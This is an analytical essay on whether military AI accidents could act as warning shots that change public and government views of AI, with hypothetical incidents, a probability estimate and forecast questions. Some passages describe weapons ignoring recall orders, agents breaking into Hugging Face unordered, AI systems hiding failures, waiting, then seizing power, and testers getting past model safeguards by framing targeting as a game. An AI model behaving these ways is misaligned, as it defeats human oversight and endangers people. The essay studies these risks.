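In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that people who expect governments to come to their senses after an AI disaster should look at what happened after COVID-19. In early 2021, he had advised fellow campaigners to treat the pandemic as a practice run by seeking a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Few researchers do this work, and governments often fund it. If governments could not stop it after a pandemic that had killed many millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, he reasoned, they would not stop AI research, which has enormous economic forces behind it and poses a more abstract danger.

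He wrote that the campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing" by October 2022. He considered the reply that their advisers were too junior and would have more influence after another 20 years. He had some sympathy for it, but wanted an argument for why reasonable people would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

The strongest objection in the comments on Soares's post is that COVID-19 is only one example, and governments can fail at an easy task and still succeed at a harder one. Commenters cited the slow spread of nuclear weapons and the bans on chemical weapons and ozone-destroying gases as successes. One recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's summary of such cases, that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". Others pointed out that both superpowers wanted to stop smaller countries from getting nuclear weapons and could pressure them.

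The older weapons cases count against Soares if he means that institutions never respond. Governments stopped nuclear tests in the atmosphere and flights with armed bombers, and landmine campaigners won a ban without the great powers. His verdict on COVID-19 may also have been early, since he gave it less than three years after the pandemic began, while the test ban took more than nine years. But according to *Will there be warning shots?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, there was still almost no international coordination on gain-of-function research by August 2025, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding the research.

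Sandberg's summary fits the cases better than a general claim about bad institutions. Countries gave up weapons they could replace or did not much want, and the biggest military powers refused the landmine ban. The summary also roughly predicts what happened in Geneva on autonomous weapons, because Russia and Ukraine increasingly rely on drones that can finish an attack under jamming. The main opponents of a treaty had heard the case for it over 12 years, and they seem to have rejected it because they want the weapons, not because they failed to understand a warning. This does little to ease Soares's larger worry, since governments and companies want advanced AI at least as much.

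Soares and Yudkowsky also argue that shocks help people who already have a plan, even if the plan doesn't fit the shock. Their example is the invasion of Iraq, which some American officials had wanted before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The end of airborne alert is a more encouraging example. McNamara had been arguing against the flights for two years when the second bomber crashed, and one order was enough to stop them. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty now have a text that 128 countries accepted, though it lacks many of the limits the supporters wanted.

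## What kind of military incident could cause wide alarm about AI?

Wide alarm about AI would be most likely if a weapon kept attacking after its operators had ordered it to stop, and killed soldiers on its own side in front of cameras. Nobody could say that a commander had ordered those deaths, and there might be no enemy to blame. Such an incident is improbable, however, and an army would have good reason to call it a radio fault. More likely incidents, such as a drone attack that kills foreign civilians, would probably make people angrier at a government without changing their view of AI much.

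### Six hypothetical incidents

In one hypothetical incident, 20 drones with the same recognition model mistake their own army's vehicles for the enemy's during an exercise and kill 12 soldiers waiting beside them. Survivors film it. The families and the press would want to know how it happened, and nobody could call it a normal act of war. The army would probably look for a person to blame, such as the officer who let the drones fly there, or suggest that an enemy had hacked them. Its findings might take months. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at their base in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, and ABC News' *Army investigation into deadly Kuwait attack stops short of assigning blame* (2026) reported the result of the inquiry on 2 December.

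The nearest precedent on video came a day after that attack, when three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. People filmed one spiralling down in flames, but a Kuwaiti pilot had reportedly fired the missiles, and all the crews parachuted to safety, according to NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*. The level of alarm would also depend on whose soldiers died. An American strike in Somalia in 2016 killed up to 22 members of friendly local forces, and a similar accident with an AI-guided weapon would alarm far fewer voters in Washington than one that killed 22 Americans.

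If an autonomous air-defence battery shot down an airliner, the incident would be world news within hours, and every country with citizens aboard would demand an explanation. AI's role would be much harder to establish. Investigators could recover the airliner's flight recorders, but these would not show why the battery fired, and the army that owned the battery would have its logs. The army might also lie at first. In January 2020, Iran denied for three days that its forces had shot down a Ukrainian airliner.

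The *Vincennes* is the nearest precedent for the machine's part in such an accident. The nearest precedent for the politics is the Korean airliner that Soviet forces shot down in September 1983, killing 269 people, including an American congressman, as Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None*. Americans were furious with the Soviet Union. The next year governments amended the main treaty on civil aviation to say that states must refrain from using weapons against airliners in flight. The amendment didn't restrict any weapon, and the outcry after an AI shootdown could easily lead to a rule about where airliners may fly instead of limits on the weapon.

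Suppose an army sends 40 drones into an enemy town with instructions to destroy military vehicles, but the drones kill 60 people in cars and buses. The nearest precedent is the drone strike in Zaporizhzhia. People would know about the deaths at once, and if enough wreckage survived, they might learn of AI's role within weeks. Campaigners are already calling for a treaty on autonomous weapons. But most people would blame the country that launched the drones. Many might see the software as another example of that army's cruelty, or as an excuse for it.

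AI's part can also stay hidden for years. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, software from Project Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two farm labourers and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. By then the Pentagon had rejected Barakat's claim.

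A weapon that attacks despite a recall order comes closest to what people fear from advanced AI. Suppose operators call off a drone attack because the soldiers ahead are on their own side, and the drones acknowledge the order but attack anyway. It would be hard to blame the officer who had tried to stop them. No such case involving a weapon has been confirmed. The nearest real precedent is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which nobody had ordered. The army could suppress the alarm quite easily, though, because a video would show the attack but not the recall order. Without the radio log or a witness from the control room, the public would take the attack for ordinary friendly fire.

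If automated forces set off a border clash between major powers, much as the two patrol fleets did in the earlier example, people would readily see that it concerned them but would have trouble finding out what had happened. Each government would say that the other had fired first, and each might believe it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* makes a similar prediction about an AI-assisted cyberattack during a geopolitical crisis, with the backlash directed at the rival rather than the technology. Alarm about AI would probably have to wait until the crisis had passed and somebody had published the logs. The nearest precedent is Iran's shooting down of an American drone in 2019, though people made the decisions on both sides.

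A leaked nuclear near miss would differ from the other five incidents because nobody would have died. Suppose documents show that an AI model gave a president's advisers a false warning that an attack had begun, and that only one officer objected. The leak might establish AI's part in the incident, unless the government called the documents fake. The nearest precedent is the false Soviet warning of September 1983, and by the time it came out, few people were still frightened of a nuclear first strike. Officials would say that the safeguards had worked because a person caught the mistake. A likely demand is to keep AI out of nuclear warning systems, which would be sensible but much narrower than caution about advanced AI.

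The table sets these incidents against the five conditions for alarm about AI. The entries are judgements.

| Incident | Becomes known | AI's part established | Seen as a failure or a wrong | Felt to concern the audience | Leads to a demand about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own soldiers die on video | Yes | Perhaps, from the army's logs | Yes, probably the army's | Yes, in that country | Perhaps |
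| Airliner shot down | Yes | Doubtful without the army's help | Yes, the state's | Yes, widely | Unlikely |
| Swarm kills unselected civilians | Yes | Perhaps, from wreckage | Yes, the attacker's | Mostly near the victims | Unlikely, more about the weapon |
| Weapon ignores a recall | The deaths, but perhaps not the order | Yes, if the logs come out | Yes, the weapon's | Yes | Likely |
| Border clash | Yes | Doubtful during the crisis | Yes, the other side's | Yes, very widely | Perhaps, later |
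| Leaked nuclear near miss | Yes | Yes, if the documents are detailed | Disputed | Yes | Likely, but about nuclear forces |

### Recognition errors and unintended goals

Public alarm would not by itself make any of these incidents good evidence about advanced AI. A drone that mistakes a lorry for a tank has a poor recognition model, and would make the mistake less often with better training data. But a system that pursues a goal its makers did not intend becomes more dangerous as it improves, because it can recognise everything around it correctly and still attack the wrong thing. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* therefore looks for incidents in which an AI system shows impressive abilities and is also clearly misaligned. It doubts, for example, that an AI system occasionally writing insecure code would be a great warning. A drone confused by a camouflage net would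 show neither impressive abilities nor clear misalignment.

How good the recall case is as evidence depends on why the drones carried on. If a drone had lost its radio link, it never got the order, and the remedy is a better radio or a rule that drones must turn back when they lose contact. Investigators could check by replaying the flight in a simulator with the recorded sensor data and delivering the order without interference. If the drone turned back, the radio link was the cause. If it still attacked, they could remove the targets and send the order again. A drone that obeyed only when there were no targets had probably learned in training that destroying targets was worth more than obeying. That would be a small but real case of an unintended goal, much like that of the imaginary drone that killed its operator.

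Even a crude error can reveal a problem that weapons share with advanced AI, if the fault lies in how people test and supervise software. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, wrote in a report quoted by Brookings that the battlefield will always vary more than the limited data engineers use to build and check autonomous systems. Similarly, developers of a large AI model can test it in only some of the situations where it will be used, so they may not know what it has learned until it is used in a new one. A drone that misidentifies a lorry is weak evidence of this problem, since recognition models are well known to make mistakes, but the evidence is stronger if the drone had passed every test its developers could devise.

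Weak oversight is another shared problem. In September 2026, critics told a hearing in Washington that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If an army keeps using software after its own staff have said they can't check the output in time, an accident shows how that institution behaves under pressure. A company racing to release a powerful model might behave the same way. The software's sophistication hardly matters for this comparison, so the shootdowns by Patriot batteries in 2003 would count.

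The gap between crude weapons and advanced AI may also be closing, because general-purpose models can now pick targets from images. According to the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika, the American startup Vals AI had leading American and Chinese models choose targets from drone and satellite pictures in simulated autonomous operations. The models complied with almost no objections and often chose civilians, ambulances, wounded men or surrendering soldiers. In one scenario, Claude Opus 5.5 chose the school in Minab in 70 percent of cases. The testers bypassed the models' safety restrictions by presenting the mission as a computer game, and most models continued even after learning of casualties.

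The models may have chosen the school because of a recognition error, since human analysts with satellite images also failed to recognize it. But a recognition error cannot explain why the models continued after news of casualties. Continuing isn't clearly misalignment either, because the models were doing what their users had asked, and a model that believes it is playing a game has less reason to stop. The result does suggest that a change of wording can defeat developers' safeguards against harm. If a weapon running on one of these models hit a school, people could reasonably ask what else the model was being trusted with, and millions of them would have it on their phones.

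### An illustrative estimate

A rough calculation shows why wide alarm is less likely than the incidents themselves. It considers a case in which a weapon that uses machine learning to recognise targets kills at least five of its own side's soldiers in one incident before the end of 2028. Every number below is an assumption, and each probability after the first is the chance of that step if everything in the rows above it has happened.

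| What has to happen | Assumed chance | Assumed low and high values | Overall chance with the low and high values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The incident occurs | 20% | 5% to 50% | 0.07% to 0.72% |
| It becomes known, with video | 50% | 30% to 90% | 0.17% to 0.52% |
| Somebody establishes AI's part | 40% | 15% to 80% | 0.11% to 0.58% |
| People see it mainly as the AI's failure | 30% | 5% to 70% | 0.05% to 0.67% |
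| A wide audience feels that it concerns them | 60% | 40% to 90% | 0.19% to 0.43% |
| Someone turns this into a demand about AI in general | 40% | 10% to 80% | 0.07% to 0.58% |

Multiplying the assumed chances gives the overall figure:

0.20 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.0029

That is about 0.3 percent, or one chance in 350. The last column changes one input at a time. Because the inputs are multiplied together, the one whose plausible values differ by the largest factor matters most. Here that is the chance that people see the deaths mainly as the AI's failure. Raising it from 5 to 70 percent raises the result 14-fold, while raising the chance that the incident occurs from 5 to 50 percent raises the result tenfold. How concerned the audience feels matters least, since people care about their own soldiers in any case.

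The range for blame is wide because there is little evidence. Participants in the humanoid robot experiment blamed the officer more than the robot, but the robot had not killed anyone on its own side. Jungherr and colleagues want researchers to test whether support for military AI changes when a survey describes particular battlefield outcomes. A pollster could run such a test cheaply by giving each respondent one of the six incidents at random and asking who was at fault and what should happen next, including to AI outside the military. The answers would be about an imaginary event, but they would narrow the most important range in the table.

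Suppose a weapon has a 3 percent chance of ignoring a recall, and the five later chances are 50, 60, 70, 60 and 60 percent. The overall chance that such an incident occurs and causes alarm about AI in general is then 0.23 percent. That is nearly as high as for the deaths in the table, although the incident is almost seven times less likely. Once it had happened, it would have a 7.6 percent chance of causing such alarm, compared with 1.4 percent for the deaths.

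Estimates of this kind usually come out too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky has called the error the multiple-stage fallacy. People list many stages, forget that the probability of each later stage should assume that all the earlier ones succeeded, and multiply the probabilities to get a tiny number. The conditions here also tend to hold or fail together. Suppose that one incident in five is clear-cut, with good video, complete logs and an obvious software fault, so that each of the five later conditions has an 80 percent chance. In the other four, the facts are unclear and each condition has a 35 percent chance. The average per condition is then 44 percent, close to the average in the table, but the overall chance is 1.4 percent instead of 0.3 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the clear-cut cases.

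So the figure of one in 350 shouldn't be quoted as a forecast. The calculation is more useful for showing that a few well-documented incidents could matter more than many poorly documented ones. That would make a military's willingness to publish its logs about as important as the number of accidents it has. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect publication to get harder, because an army with fewer people on the battlefield has fewer witnesses to its failures. They propose detailed public reports on how autonomous weapons perform and independent observers in the command centres that run them.

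### Which lesson would people draw?

Even an alarming incident could lead people to any of several conclusions, and caution about advanced AI is only one of them.

Armed forces usually conclude that they need better testing and training. An article in War on the Rocks argues that agencies should pay close attention when autonomous systems fail, fix what they can and scrap a project if they can't reduce the remaining risk enough, but not let every bad headline derail development. This approach can produce improvements. For example, Larry Lewis, a researcher quoted by Brookings, suggests that forces use "tactical patience" by having an uncrewed vehicle move closer to a possible threat and risk being hit before anyone decides to fire, since nobody is aboard. Such a rule would have made the patrol boats in the earlier example much safer, but it would not address AI systems outside the armed forces.

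Others would conclude that people should keep the decision to kill. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues this from his experience in an Army Ranger platoon during a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Soldiers also shoot the wrong people, as Ramos acknowledges in his title, and supporters of autonomous weapons will say so after any accident. The demand for human judgement leads most directly to banning or limiting these weapons. A shocking incident could quickly help campaigners for such limits, because they already have a draft text and a negotiating forum. People who want to restrict advanced AI have much less in place.

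If an enemy's weapon killed people, the public would mostly want to punish the enemy. People didn't need a theory about AI to condemn the attack in Zaporizhzhia, for example. Sanctions, export controls and more air defence would be natural responses.

An incident could also make governments arm faster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues this with a mathematical model of rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. In the model, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe hurts both sides whoever causes it. A warning shot makes each side expect a larger loss from a catastrophe.

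A warning shot may not slow anybody down. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that two rival countries both think either side's system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with damage D. The expected loss is 0.1 × D whichever country deploys first, so a larger D gives neither a reason to wait. If a country thinks its own system has a 10 percent chance of causing the catastrophe and its rival's has a 20 percent chance, deploying first reduces its expected loss by 0.1 × D. A warning shot that doubles D also doubles that reduction, so the country has more reason to hurry. The paper concludes that a warning shot would help only if it were severe enough to change the payoffs, for example by getting governments to make developers pay for the harm they cause.

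That conclusion assumes that somebody will deploy the system whatever happens. If both sides could stop and check that the other had stopped, a larger D would be a reason to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful in this way, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Its evidence is that governments have already responded to fears of losing control. After experts warned publicly in 2023, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and by May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. The paper concedes that greater concern does not necessarily change policy. These steps also required much less of governments than a moratorium would.

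Incidents involving battlefield weapons may be less likely to cause a backlash than those involving AGI, because the weapons' owners can already see their benefit. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* expects little backlash even from a sudden leap in drone software, such as an advance that let one drone defeat ten running the previous best software. Governments that had the software would want more of it, and those that lagged behind would want to catch up. Even if such a drone accidentally attacked its own side, governments might respond by investing more, to build a version that didn't.

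There is some reason to expect caution to spread to AI in general. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that autonomous weapons could provoke a public backlash that leads to limits on AI research as a whole. Amitai and Oren, whose arguments Asia Times summarises, likewise worry that unregulated weapons could tarnish people's view of AI and deprive society of some of its benefits. Many people who fear advanced AI would welcome this wider caution, but these writers regard it as a danger, so wishful thinking doesn't explain their prediction. It is still only a prediction, and the survey by Jungherr and colleagues can't show whether a military disaster would change people's general view of AI, because it was taken at one point in time.

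People may also need some preparation to connect an incident to the wider risks of AI. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that by default a disaster leads to confusion, blame for the wrong thing, or people getting used to it, and that it serves as a warning only to those who already understood what such an event would mean. Senator Hawley's inquiry fits this, since it followed researchers' public warnings. If the post is right, anyone hoping that an incident will change people's minds would have to do most of the persuading beforehand.

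### Military accidents in published scenarios

Few published scenarios for AI warning shots involve a weapon that simply hits the wrong target. Most assume either a weapon that works as intended or an AI system far more capable than any in a drone.

| Scenario | What happens | What it assumes about the AI | Expected reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film | Tiny drones kill politicians and students whom unknown attackers chose | It works perfectly | Viewers should demand a ban |
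| Armed robots in *Warning shots for AI existential risk* | Robots police or fight people in a wealthy democracy | It works as its owners intend | Shock, if people aren't already used to it |
| Failed takeover in *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* | An AI system escapes and takes over only North Korea | It is as clever as a very smart politician | Wide support for AI safety |
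| "AI soldiers will desert", a reply to that post | Military AI systems abandon their tasks and hide it | It is useful but unreliable | Most people see a serious problem |

The campaigners who made the film *Slaughterbots*, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wanted people to fear a weapon in the wrong hands. The weapon in the film works as designed. If a similar attack happened, people would blame the attackers, and there would be a strong case for banning the weapon but little change in the case for slowing AI research.

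*Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers whether wide alarm could follow a drone campaign against people not yet used to drones, such as a Russian incursion into Poland, or the use of robots on the streets of a rich country. It argues that either is unlikely to come as a sudden shock, because the steps towards them have been gradual. Drones dropped tear gas on crowds in 2018 and 2024, which caused regional outrage but no lasting response. In April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only uncrewed machines, and the press treated it as defence-industry news. Ukraine's defence ministry counted nearly 24,500 missions by ground robots in the first quarter of that year. An accident might cause alarm where the normal use of these robots has not, because people who are used to a weapon may still be shocked when it attacks their own troops.

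Daniel Kokotajlo thought in 2020 that scenarios like the takeover of North Korea were not very plausible. He believed that only a narrow range of AI capability would let a system do frightening damage but still fail to take over. A system in that range would probably realise it could not yet take over, and wait. He gave about a 5 percent chance to one exception, in which a system with little to gain from waiting gambles on seizing power and fails.

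The commenter who wrote about deserting soldiers rejected the narrow range, at least for events that kill or frighten many people without threatening a country. He expected many large failures that look like malice, attempts to cover them up, and occasional high-profile incidents. He also thought developers might eliminate the visible failures one at a time, leaving only AI systems patient enough to hide theirs.

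So far, events have fit the commenter's view better. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could not have taken over a country, yet what they did alarmed officials. No military system is known to have done anything comparable, and neither writer gave a probability for a battlefield accident. The commenter's last point is also a reason to worry about how an army would respond. If engineers fix every drone that visibly disobeys, the remaining ones may be safe, or they may disobey only in conditions nobody tests.

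*If Anyone Builds It* focuses less on which event occurs than on who is there to respond. It describes a hypothetical international coalition that monitors AI closely, catches a system that has nearly escaped and learns to be more careful. It argues that the world is nowhere near that organised and could not take full advantage of such a warning. Even the US Army, which had investigators who could trace the Patriot shootdowns to their causes, changed how it used the weapon only after people had died.

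### Three forecast questions

Forecasters can test these expectations if the questions have dates, thresholds and named sources for resolving them. The same deadline, 31 December 2028, suits all three.

1. *Will a government or an official inquiry publicly confirm that a weapon using machine learning to recognise targets killed at least five of its own or allied soldiers in one incident?* The incident must happen after 1 January 2027. An official report or statement would settle the question, or an account of one by at least two of Reuters, the Associated Press and AFP. Strikes whose exact target a person had marked do not count.
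2. *Will the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agree to negotiate a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, or adopt one?* The final reports of their meetings, which the UN publishes, would settle it.
3. *Will at least 4 percent of Americans name technology as the country's most important problem in two monthly Gallup polls in a row?* Gallup's published table would settle it, under the category "advancement of computers/technology" or a new one for AI.

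The estimate's assumptions give the first question a probability of about 4 percent (0.20 × 0.50 × 0.40). The true figure could be lower, because an outside group might establish AI's role without any government confirming it. It could also be higher, because a government could confirm a case that nobody had filmed. Forecasters could use a database of AI incidents to find candidates, but they shouldn't rely on it alone to settle the question. OECD's *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapon Tested by U.S. Military* (2025), an entry in one such database, counts a gun under test as an AI incident partly because it had jammed, which could lead to harm. The entry's explanation is marked as AI-generated.

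The November 2026 conference extended the talks to 2028, which gave forecasters a natural deadline for the second question. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International called the extension "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Under the consensus rule, a yes would mean that Russia and the United States had both stopped objecting. That would be good evidence of alarm about a weapon but much weaker evidence of alarm about AI, and forecasters should check whether delegates' statements cite a particular incident before crediting it with the change.

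The Gallup question measures the public's concern about technology most directly. In a poll of about 1,000 people, a rise to 4 percent from the 1 percent or less that Gallup found up to September 2026 is unlikely to be sampling error. But job losses or another escape by a company's agents could cause that rise as easily as a drone incident could. To tell these causes apart, forecasters could also ask whether, if the first question resolves yes, the average of the three polls after the confirmation will be at least three points above the average of the three before it. A yes could still be a coincidence, but a no after a filmed and officially confirmed accident would be strong evidence that even the deaths of a country's own soldiers do not make most people think of AI as a leading national problem.
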